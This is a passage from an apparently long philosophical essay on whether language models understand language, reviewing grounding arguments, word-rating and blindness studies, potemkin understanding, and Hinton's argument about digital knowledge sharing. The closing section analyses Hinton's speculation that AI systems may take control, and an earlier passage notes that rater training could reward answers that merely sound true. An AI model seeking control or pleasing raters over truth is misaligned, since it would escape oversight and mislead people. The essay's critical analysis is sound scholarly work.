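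The intuition is also weaker for language models than for the octopus. Two castaways on similar islands have little reason to describe a coconut to each other, but language models are trained on text such as encyclopaedias and novels, which describe things for readers who have never seen them. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer 2022) reports a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

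### Word relations, inherited reference and function

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected premise 2 in 2022. They argued that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts. This is plausible for many words. Someone who infers from "the trunk is larger than the suitcase" that the suitcase is smaller understands most of what "larger" means. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns to refer to. Text contains plenty of evidence about how words relate to one another.

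If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model can have much of the meaning of such words with only text. But relations among words do not settle what the words refer to. On a mirror image of the Earth, people would write, as we do, that most people are right-handed and that the heart lies slightly to the left, but their "left" would name the side we call right. Every relation among the words would be identical in the two worlds. The octopus therefore could not learn from any amount of reading which side "left" is, though a single gesture could show it.

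Another reply is that words inherit their reference from earlier speakers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other people in his community could tell the two trees apart. In 2023, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models, arguing that a model's word "elm" can refer to elms because the people who wrote its training text were referring to elms.

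If a model's words inherit their reference from human speakers, its sentences are about something, since a sentence about elms can be true or false whatever produced it. This does not show that the model understands them, because the sentences in a printed encyclopaedia are also about elms, and nobody thinks the encyclopaedia understands them. Saul Kripke's similar theory of names requires each new speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model has any such intention. Inherited reference also does not show that an inner state of the model stands for elms, which premise U2 of the understanding argument requires.

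Coelho Mollo and Millière's own reply is about a model's inner states. Like defenders of teleosemantics, they appeal to a system's history, but they replace natural selection with training. Training on prediction alone gives them little support, because the penalty depends only on the next token, so a state could persist just because it helps to predict the word "Paris". Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters prefer true answers, this training will favour states that match the facts, and a state may acquire the function of tracking where the Eiffel Tower is. That state would then be wrong if the tower were somewhere else, even if nobody read the output.

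This reply would help U2 most. Its weakness is that raters may reward an answer that merely sounds true, in which case the state's function might be to please them. Training on programs that a computer runs and checks avoids this problem, but it gives the model states about programs, not towers. Anyone who agrees with Hutto and Myin that a function is not enough for content will also reject the reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about the world, and leave aside whether the model understands or knows anything.

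### Ratings of 4,442 words

Premise 3 is a claim about what anyone could learn from text, so experiments can provide evidence about it. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a model trained on text does not differ measurably from a grounded one, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far. It uses ratings of 4,442 English words from two existing collections. In the first, 829 people had rated words on nine scales. The researchers used seven of these, including how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to imagine each thing is. In the second, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state,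 and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions that people had received to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google, four times each. They had to change "do you experience" to "do human beings experience" because the model kept answering that it had no body.

They then calculated how closely each model's ranking of the words matched the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives these figures:

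| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with one another, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well two people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, they found no good evidence that the model agreed less. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six of those involved GPT-4.

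GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. To find out whether the images mattered, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each scale correlates with sight in the human ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. If images helped, the models trained on them should gain most on the scales that correlate most with sight, and they did. A scale's correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

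Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images, because the companies do not publish how their models differ. Two of their results suggest caution about crediting images for GPT-4's improvement. On taste, GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other, by 2.8 standard deviations, while GPT-4 agreed with them as much as they agreed with each other. Pictures convey little about taste, so some of that improvement must have come from GPT-4 being a better model in other ways. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and DeepSeek trained that model only on text. Images may well help, but text evidently contains more information about the senses than GPT-3.5 learned from it.

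It is also uncertain how much the ratings show about grounding. They test whether a model can reproduce what people say about their experience, which someone could learn to do without sharing that experience. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings, although the training gave them no new senses. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how far anyone can separate language from sensory experience if language already carries so much sensory information.

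Newer models still differ from people in which properties of a concept they mention. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between people's answers and those of 21 models. It also examined the internals of Google's Gemma models and found some evidence of features related to the senses, internal states and social life. A model may therefore hold information about the bodily or social side of an abstract concept but mention it less readily than people do.

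### Colour without sight

John Locke thought that a blind person might learn that marigolds are called yellow but would miss what colour really is. Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this on people blind from birth. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), the blind participants understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that they made similar inferences about new kinds of object after learning only what category each belonged to. They could not have memorised those answers from conversation, so they must have had some general understanding of how colour works.

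In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) used a task much like Xu and colleagues'. They asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much people experience each of 100 things through each sense. Twelve of the blind participants had been blind from birth, and the others had become blind by the age of five. The average rating for sight was 4.09 among the blind and 4.36 among the sighted. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

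The averages also hide some disagreement about particular things. Across the 100 words, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell, but only 0.55 for sight. For sight, blind participants rated kerosene 2.47 and perfume 2.12, while sighted participants rated them 0.84 and 3.47. Speed and colleagues suggest that blind participants rated perfume lower because blind people have little experience of what perfume bottles look like. They also describe an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

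Associations between colours and other qualities show a similar pattern. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who went blind early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

These findings are good evidence against the idea that each word needs its own sensory experience. They are weaker evidence against premise 3 than they first appear, because a blind person, unlike the octopus, has handled bananas and knows what a surface is and what it is for two things to be alike. She can also ask questions and have people correct her. She is like the dictionary learner who already knows what a horse is and learns "foal" from its definition. Harnad could accept all of these results and still say that a system with no grounded words has no way to begin learning what words mean.

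### A camera and an arm

Few of the leading models of 2026 learn from text alone. A typical image-trained model cuts a picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers as long as the list for a token, so the transformer can process squares and words together. Training on pictures with captions brings the numbers for a photograph of a horse close to those for the word "horse". The octopus argument as stated does not apply to such a model, because premise 5 is false of it.

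Harnad's *Language writ large* (2025) says that models such as ChatGPT completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words to the things they name through sensing and acting. Image training supplies part of this, since a model that can pick out the horse in a new photograph has at least some ability to find what the word names, though it cannot walk up to the horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue instead that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A network trained to match pictures with captions, for example, might have states whose only function is to do that matching.

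Robot controllers go further because their outputs change what they next receive, even when the robot works badly. This is not true of a model that is only reading. Google DeepMind built RT-2 (2023) by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of people operating a robot arm. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", RT-2 writes the next small movement as a string of numbers, much as it would write words. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. Gemini Robotics (2025) takes the same general approach with a newer model. If developers also train such a robot on whether it gets hold of the apple, training preserves a state that tracks the apple's position because it tracked the apple correctly. That meets the demand for a function much more directly than human ratings do.

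The philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room argument preceded Harnad's, imagined himself in a room, following rules for manipulating Chinese characters that he did not understand. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that he thought adding cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", because their signals would reach him as further symbols. But a retina also sends the brain only electrical pulses. If signals from a camera can't ground anything merely because they are signals, it is hard to see how signals from an eye could.

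Whether a camera and an arm would satisfy a critic who favors embodied cognition depends on what she claims. If she thinks concepts depend on the kind of body that acquires them, a robot with a two-fingered gripper could have grounded concepts of gripping, though not quite human ones. If she thinks the body is part of the thinking system, the robot's body could fill that role. A follower of Brooks would welcome the constant exchange between camera and arm but doubt that the robot needs inner representations to manage it.

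An enactive critic would hardly be persuaded. By her standard, the robot does not engage in sense-making, because its arm does not decay when it stops working and the apple is no better for the robot than a stone. Her objection is now that apples would mean nothing to a machine even if it could refer to them, find them and pick them up.

Masi (2026), in *No Consciousness?*, accepts that sensors and a body might help an AI system connect symbols to things, but argues that real meaning also requires conscious experience. On his view, a robot that feels nothing when it bites into an apple does not know what "sweet" means, even if it reliably sorts sweet apples from sour ones. The blind participants' knowledge of colour is difficult to explain on this view, because they have never experienced yellow but can explain why two bananas share it. Masi could answer that they draw on other conscious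 experiences, which no one has shown a robot to have.

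## Whether stored representations amount to understanding

Masi objects to premise U1, that to understand a subject is to hold and use accurate representations of it, by arguing that understanding requires conscious experience. Other critics reject U1 without appealing to consciousness. They think understanding requires a body, a life among other speakers, or something to lose. If they are right, experiments on Claude's inner states cannot by themselves show that it understands anything.

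### Hinton's claim

According to the University of Bristol's online abstract for his June 2025 lecture, Hinton thinks language models "understand language in much the same way as we do" and are by far the best model anyone has of how people understand language.

His case starts from the small family-tree network, which he thinks reconciled two theories of meaning. On one theory, the meaning of a word is a set of features, so "niece" might combine being female with being a generation younger. On the other, the meaning of a word lies in how it relates to other words in sentences. His network combined the two, because it learned the features for each name by predicting how sentences ended. His argument seems to be this:

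1. Language models turn words into features and use the interactions between those features to predict the next word.
2. This is the best account anyone has of how people understand language.
3. So people probably understand language in this way.
4. Therefore language models understand language in much the same way as people.

The evidence for the first step is good. The move from the second to the third is weaker, because the best account available may still be a poor one. Children need far less language than models do. A child who hears 10 million words a year has heard 100 million by the age of ten, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. Hinton could reply that two learners can reach the same understanding by different routes. He also doesn't need the comparison with people to defend U1, because a model might understand in its own way, just as aeroplanes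 fly without flapping their wings.

### A ball on a box

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul try to work out what sort of knowledge a language model could have. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier.

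Anyone who imagines the objects will give the same answer to both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were, based on its training text. This works for familiar phrases, such as "a ball on a box", but is unreliable for rarer ones.

Yildirim and Paul therefore distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can give mostly true and relevant answers across a wide range of tasks. Worldly knowledge is what people ordinarily have, and it depends on a world model, an inner structure that matches how things in the world are arranged and what causes what. They grant that language models have instrumental knowledge and ask how much worldly knowledge comes with it. For example, a program might translate well between French and English by learning which phrases go together, with hardly any knowledge of what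 the phrases describe.

Training on prediction could produce some worldly knowledge, because a model's weights are far too small to store its training text. Training therefore favours compact ways of predicting the text, and one compact way to predict descriptions of falling objects is to represent how objects fall. But there are many other ways to compress text, so Yildirim and Paul admitted that crediting language models with world models took "a leap of faith". They thought Othello-GPT showed that doing so could be justified. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, each with its own token, and most of the world does not divide up so neatly. Models trained on ordinary language had done less well. In one study, the similarities between the models' representations of colours correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people see.

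Yildirim and Paul also cite Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, who point out that the brain regions for language are separate from those for other kinds of thinking. Mahowald and colleagues infer that a system could master the rules of English while knowing little about what English sentences are about. This is another reason to doubt Hinton's comparison, since people seem to understand what they hear partly by using brain regions that do not specialise in language.

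GPT-4 made its mistake about the cube three years ago. Claude uses a single state for France to find its capital, language and continent, which suggests that newer models depend less on familiar phrases. Still, a link between a country and its capital is much simpler than a model of what makes a box topple.

### Whether a tool can know anything

Yildirim and Paul's article appeared in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, where Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024) that language models have neither kind of knowledge. Evan Thompson had helped to found the enactive account three decades earlier. Their main argument is short:

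1. Only an agent can know anything.
2. A language model is a tool that people build and use for their own purposes, so it is not an agent.
3. Therefore a language model knows nothing.

Some critics argue that language models, like maps and abacuses, can store representations without understanding them. People need knowledge to draw or follow a map, but the map itself does not know the route and has no destination of its own.

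The comparison to a map suits a file of weights better than a running model. A map does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas Claude's "spider" state leads to the answer "8" without a reader. But a pocket calculator also works without a reader, and few people would say that it knows arithmetic, so working without a reader is not enough for a model to know something.

The second premise has a bigger problem, which is that a thing can be useful to people in the way a tool is and still be an agent. People breed and train guide dogs to serve human purposes, and a guide dog still knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that a dog has purposes of its own, such as eating and staying out of traffic. That answer is sensible, but it changes the argument, because a language model would then be disqualified for having no needs rather than for being used by people. The reply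 to Yildirim and Paul only hints at this, in remarks that maps have no debts to pay and that people learn by making the differences they need and want to make as living, social beings.

Goddu and colleagues' second argument is about causes. Suppose a woman sees coloured lights on her wall, always in the order green, yellow, red. She can predict the next colour without realising that a traffic light outside produces the lights, or that they would stop if someone switched it off. Goddu and colleagues hold that our knowledge of the world rests on grasping what makes things happen, and that children learn this from their own and other people's actions and could not get it from any amount of prediction.

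Goddu and colleagues are right about the lights, because the sequence contains no information about what would change it. But people constantly write about what they did and what happened as a result. Someone who reads repair manuals can learn that a blown fuse stops a lamp from working, even if she has never touched a fuse. Goddu and colleagues could reply that she understands the manual only because she has moved other things herself. This resembles the reply Harnad could give about blind people and colour, and it is hard to test because every human reader has moved things.

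Besides training models to predict, developers reward them for writing programs that work. Goddu and colleagues reserve the term "instrumental knowledge" for what people and animals acquire by finding out how outcomes depend on their actions, and this training at least outwardly resembles that process. A rat that learns to press a lever for food differs from the model because it needs the food. The argument about causes therefore also depends on needs, but Goddu and colleagues do not explain why something without needs could not know what causes what.

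### Bodies, partners and risks

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) do more to explain why needs might matter. They think inflated claims about language models rest on the assumptions that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that data could contain all of it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that he doesn't know anyone who would defend either assumption. Hinton's claim doesn't depend on either, since people understand English without knowing all of it.

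Birhane and McGann's own account treats language as something people do together, and they identify three features of it that language models lack:

- **Embodiment.** A speaker acts with a body that has its own abilities and history.
- **Participation.** More than one participant steers the exchange.
- **Precariousness.** The exchange can break down, and the speaker has something to lose.

They illustrate this with "algospeak", the coded vocabulary that people use on heavily moderated websites. Someone who writes "unalive" instead of "kill" is trying to stop software from hiding her post. She and her readers made a new word because they had something at stake.

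A robot has a body of some kind, so the first condition excludes chatbots but not every machine. On participation, *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) gives an enactive analysis of conversations with language models and finds only one autonomous agent in them, the human, who carries all the meaning. It distinguishes two ways people use each other's words. An employee may repeat a colleague's favourite phrase as a quotation, briefly speaking as the colleague would. If she keeps using it, the phrase becomes part of her own speech.

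A model whose weights stay fixed can do something like the first during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't lastingly change how it writes. Models differ from people in this way, but the difference doesn't show that models fail to understand, because H.M., the patient with amnesia, still understood what people said to him. A model also adjusts its answers when the user corrects it, so both the user's words and the model's affect where the conversation goes.

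Precariousness is the condition that matters most to enactivists. It can't require a person to have a stake in the particular subject, because a judge with nothing to gain or lose from a contract may well understand it better than the companies that signed it. An enactivist will answer that the judge is still a living being, to whom things in general matter. That is true, but it doesn't explain what being alive contributes to her reading of the contract. Perhaps it helps that she knows what it is to lose money or break a promise. This explanation is plausible for contracts, but much less plausible for understanding how many carbon atoms are in sucrose.

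*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) turns all three of Birhane and McGann's conditions into specifications that engineers can build and inspect. Its version of precariousness requires that an exchange change the prospects of the body taking part in it. If this version is good enough, the conditions exclude today's chatbots but not every possible machine. Critics who consider an engineered risk only an imitation of a real one need to say what it lacks.

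### Fluent language without a living speaker

Descartes thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and he denied that a machine could do it. Now that machines come close, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn of what they call linguistic pareidolia. People tend to perceive a mind behind coherent text, much as they see faces in clouds, and knowing that a program produced the text may not prevent this. Better text could strengthen the impression. Freire and colleagues do not conclude that every such impression is mistaken. Their warning is a good reason to distrust a user's impressions during a conversation, but it applies less to evidence from experiments in which researchers alter a model's inner states.

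Goddu and colleagues go much further. They deny that the ability to predict what comes next, however robust, could amount to knowledge of the world, so on their view no set of correct answers would count. One can legitimately define knowledge by something other than performance. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery because the central bank did not issue it. But someone who defines knowledge this way can no longer use a machine's lack of knowledge to predict what it will fail to do. She cannot say that a model will give bad legal advice because it does not know the law, since on her definition it could give perfect advice without knowing the law.

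Many embodied and enactive theorists used to make exactly this sort of prediction. The preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out that they long considered the linguistic competence of today's models impossible for anything that lacked sense-making, the perspective of a living being to whom things matter. They now face a dilemma:

- If competence of this kind does require sense-making, then language models make sense of things without a living body.
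- If language models do not make sense of things, then such competence never required it.

The preprint applies the dilemma to a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who maintain that no AI system comes close to recognising what is relevant. That claim was persuasive largely because earlier programs had failed, and *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models have since overcome the problem of common sense in practice. It adds that the second option would undermine the book's central claim that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. It therefore recommends the first, and proposes that enactivists accept language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a body made of technology.

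The second option seems less damaging than the preprint suggests. A calculator adds without counting, but this doesn't show that children learn to add without counting. Similarly, human language could depend on lived experience even if a machine can produce similar sentences without any. The first option also has a problem, because calling a chatbot a sense-maker changes the meaning of the term. Enactivists tied sense-making to a being's own survival, and a chatbot's weights stay the same whether its answer is good or bad.

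In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt shows how someone might take the second option and still explain why the models are so fluent. He separates the context of a remark, the human activity it belongs to, from its co-text, the words around it. Language models compute only with co-text. According to Durt, their fluency still depends on sense-making, because people wrote the training text while making sense of their lives, and the patterns in their words can compensate remarkably well for the missing context.

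This explains the models' fluency well, but it is a less convincing reason to deny that they understand, because people also learn a great deal from the words of others. A historian of the French Revolution has only documents to go on. Durt can reply that the historian knows hunger and fear from her own life, but that reply again makes the objection depend on experience, and the objection is stronger for some subjects than for others.

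### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

Critics also have evidence that does not depend on definitions of life or agency. A model may give an answer that would show understanding in a person, then make a mistake that such a person would hardly make. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, when researchers asked it to. But when they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. It correctly answered that the word did not rhyme when they asked.

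Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, took this example as a sign that exams designed for people may not work for models. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose her. They state the idea formally:

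- Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples.
- An interpretation f gives each string the value 1 if it counts as a correct use of the concept and 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is f*.
- A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them is f*.
- A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone but differs from f* elsewhere.

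The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. An exam made of keystones is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether examples fitted each concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. When judging whether examples fitted, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing between two answers.

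In a further test, the models produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged whether what they had produced was an example. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier output about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 failed at editing in 52% of cases, so a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

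These results are awkward for anyone who credits a model with understanding because it explains things well. U1 requires a system to use its representations as well as hold them, so a model that can define a slant rhyme but can't recognise one fails U1's test for that concept. The results therefore count against U2, the premise that models meet this standard, and not against U1.

The claim that no human would fail in this way is less secure. Ryle's chess player fails in much this way, and teachers often meet pupils who can state a formula but cannot apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues addressed this by adding correct uses of the concept to the keystone, which improved the models' later performance only modestly. But they did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people. Instead, they judged from examples that a person who understood the concept would not have made the models' mistakes.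 Some of the marking was also a matter of opinion, such as whether a Reddit post about overreacting displays a particular bias.

A second, automated measure is harder to interpret. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers, some of which it had been told to make slightly wrong. On average, the grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The rate was 33% for o3-mini, although it hardly ever contradicted itself in the earlier test. One possible reason is that a model told to make an answer slightly wrong may write one that still deserves to pass.

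The study tested only models from 2024 and early 2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often models in late 2026 fail in this way. Higher benchmark scores since then would not show that newer models fail less often, because Mancoridis and colleagues think exam scores can mislead. A better test would check whether a newer model that explains a concept can also recognise it, use it and repair a faulty example of it, and would give people the same tasks for comparison.

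### Senses of "understand"

In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner trace the disputes about language models to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. More experiments are unlikely to resolve those disagreements. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest that we can still make progress by asking whether a particular system understands a particular target in a stated sense.

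They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, contains a table of measurements. The second, EQUATION, calculates the distance from the formula

d = ½gt²

On one test, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance. But for a time that is not in the table, such as 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres.

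On an ability-based account, understanding falling means performing well on tests, so EQUATION understands it better only if the tests include new cases. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands it better because it internally represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues add two requirements that either account could include: the right kind of history, such as causal contact with falling objects, and the right kind of experience.

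U1 combines the two accounts by requiring both representations and their use. Chen and colleagues give a good reason for including use. Most people would hesitate to say that a student understands Newton's law of gravitation if she keeps misapplying it, even if a scan showed that her brain encoded the law. They also describe a debate that affects U1's requirement that representations be accurate. Physicists understand motion better by thinking about frictionless planes, which do not exist. U1 should therefore require representations to be accurate only in the respects that matter for the purpose.

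In the ability-based sense, language models clearly understand a good deal, if the tests require them to apply a concept to new cases, not just define it. In the model-based sense, the evidence for understanding is good for narrow targets. Othello-GPT understands which squares are occupied, and Claude has states it uses to connect animals with their legs and countries with their capitals. The evidence is poor for some wider targets, such as the streets of Manhattan or the law of gravitation in the networks that Vafa and his colleagues trained.

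If understanding also requires the right history, whether language models understand a subject depends on whether contact with it through other people's words is enough. Such contact is enough for most of what people know about Napoleon. If understanding requires experience, nothing so far shows that language models have any, and there is no accepted way to measure it. This requirement is most plausible for subjects such as love and grief. A mother may tell her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is, even if the daughter uses the word correctly. Understanding how far a stone falls does not seem to require any particular feeling.

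The enactive demand that a system have something at stake fits neither requirement well, because it concerns what kind of thing the system is, regardless of its history or feelings. Someone who accepts this demand can accept all the experimental findings about abilities and inner states and still deny that Claude understands. People who reject it have no comparable reason to deny that Claude has the understanding U1 describes, but they should attribute that understanding one target at a time. The "spider" state is evidence that Claude connects spinning webs with having eight legs. To show that Claude understands spiders, researchers would need to find many more such connections and check that Claude uses them to work out what would happen if a spider lost a leg or a storm tore its web.

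## The argument that more stored knowledge brings domination

Understanding spiders perfectly would not give a model power over anyone. Hinton nevertheless thinks digital systems are dangerous because they can learn so much. "My guess is that they will take over," he told an audience in Toronto in October 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023). He added that he hoped he was wrong.

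### Mortal and immortal knowledge

His reasons begin with hardware. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a lecture at MIT, compares digital computers with devices that learn as brains do:

1. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on different machines. The weights therefore survive the destruction of any one machine, and Hinton calls such a model immortal.
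2. A brain-like analogue device could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware. But what it learned would work only on that hardware and would die with it.
3. Such a device can pass on what it knows only by getting another to imitate its outputs, which is slow.
4. Identical digital copies can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so each copy gains from what all the others studied.
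5. This is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and why digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.
6. Digital systems may therefore soon be much more intelligent than people. If one ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it.

The first four steps describe how computers and brains store what they learn. The fifth provides D2, the premise that digital systems will hold far more knowledge than people, and the sixth depends on D3, the premise that more knowledge gives more power. Hinton leaves D4 open, since he says only what would happen if a system wanted control. He concludes that the most urgent research question is how to make sure that such systems never want control.

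He also speaks of knowledge in the sense of D1, as content that a system holds. In an exchange reproduced on the website Digital Scholarship, he told the journalist Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion. He thinks a chatbot still knows far more than a person, so he inferred that it has a better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

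### What averaging transfers

Suppose that n copies of a network all start with the same value w for some weight. Each copy reads its own batch of text and works out the change, Δ, that would reduce its prediction penalty. All of them then adopt

new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

If one copy processes a French novel and computes an increase of 0.04 to the weight, and another processes tax law and computes a decrease of 0.02, both copies apply the average, an increase of 0.01.

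In a 2024 interview, Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton compares the way copies of a model share what they learn to sending a thousand people on a thousand different courses, after which everyone knows what everyone else learned. The comparison slightly misdescribes ordinary training, in which there is in effect one learner that reads a thousand texts at a time. When copies start from the same weights and average them after every batch, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one copy had read all the batches before changing its weights.

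The method needs identical networks because a weight has no meaning apart from its place in the network. Take two tiny networks that tell cats from dogs, each with two inner units:

| | Response to cats | Response to dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network A, unit 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Network B, unit 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network B, unit 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average, unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average, unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

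Both networks work, but their average can't tell a cat from a dog. Averaging can also fail for copies that start out identical if they train separately for too long. Claude and Gemini cannot pool what they know by averaging. One could learn from the other's answers, which is the slow method Hinton attributes to brains. Computers can write and read those answers much faster than a teacher and a pupil can, though.

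A column on a South Korean news site, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), objects that Hinton makes this sound like something models do while people use them. He has said that it is as if, whenever one of 10,000 people learned something, the rest automatically knew it. The column makes three points against him:

- Models do not learn from their conversations as they go, because their weights change mainly when a company prepares a new version.
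- Two copies may call for opposite changes to the same weight.
- Copies on different hardware do not calculate exactly the same results, because of differences in rounding.

The last two points do little to weaken D2. Averaging finds a compromise between opposite changes, as with the novel and the tax law, and small rounding errors don't prevent it. The first point is right, and it limits D2. Suppose an agent discovers today why a company's payroll program keeps failing. Other copies of the model won't know this tomorrow unless the developer keeps a record and trains on it, or the agent writes a note that they read. With a note, the copies share knowledge through text, much as people do. Developers could update weights more often, but for now they decide when a model learns by averaging and what it learns from.

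### A trillion bits against a hundred

Hinton often supports his argument by comparing bandwidth, or how much information passes from one knower to another. The University of Bristol abstract says that digital systems are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In a podcast interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. In another lecture, summarised by the website Stellar Moments, he gave figures of a billion bits for the machines and about 100 for a human sentence.

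| Exchange | Bits | Ratio to one sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spoken sentence | 10² | 1 | Stellar Moments |
| One averaging, lower figure | 10⁹ | 10⁷ (ten million) | Stellar Moments |
| One averaging, higher figure | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ (ten billion) | CEOInterviews |

The two machine figures presumably assume models of different sizes. The human figure is reasonable. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a sentence of about 100 letters would carry roughly 100 bits.

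But these ratios compare traffic, not knowledge gained. Suppose the copies of a model with a trillion weights average their changes a million times during training, which is a realistic number for a large model. By the higher figure, each copy exchanges

10¹² × 10⁶ = 10¹⁸ bits.

If the finished network stores 3.6 bits per weight, as Morris and his colleagues measured in much smaller models, it can hold only about 3.6 × 10¹² bits. Fewer than four in every million bits exchanged could therefore remain in it, and the rest must mostly repeat or correct earlier traffic. A reader can also infer more from a sentence than its 100 bits encode. A driver who knows the roads can work out from "The bridge has closed" which junctions to avoid, when to leave and whom to warn.

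The claim that chatbots know thousands of times more than a person is harder to check, because neither abstract explains how Hinton counts knowledge. One rough check is possible. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains about a billion bits. Dividing the network's capacity by this gives

(3.6 × 10¹²)/10⁹ = 3,600,

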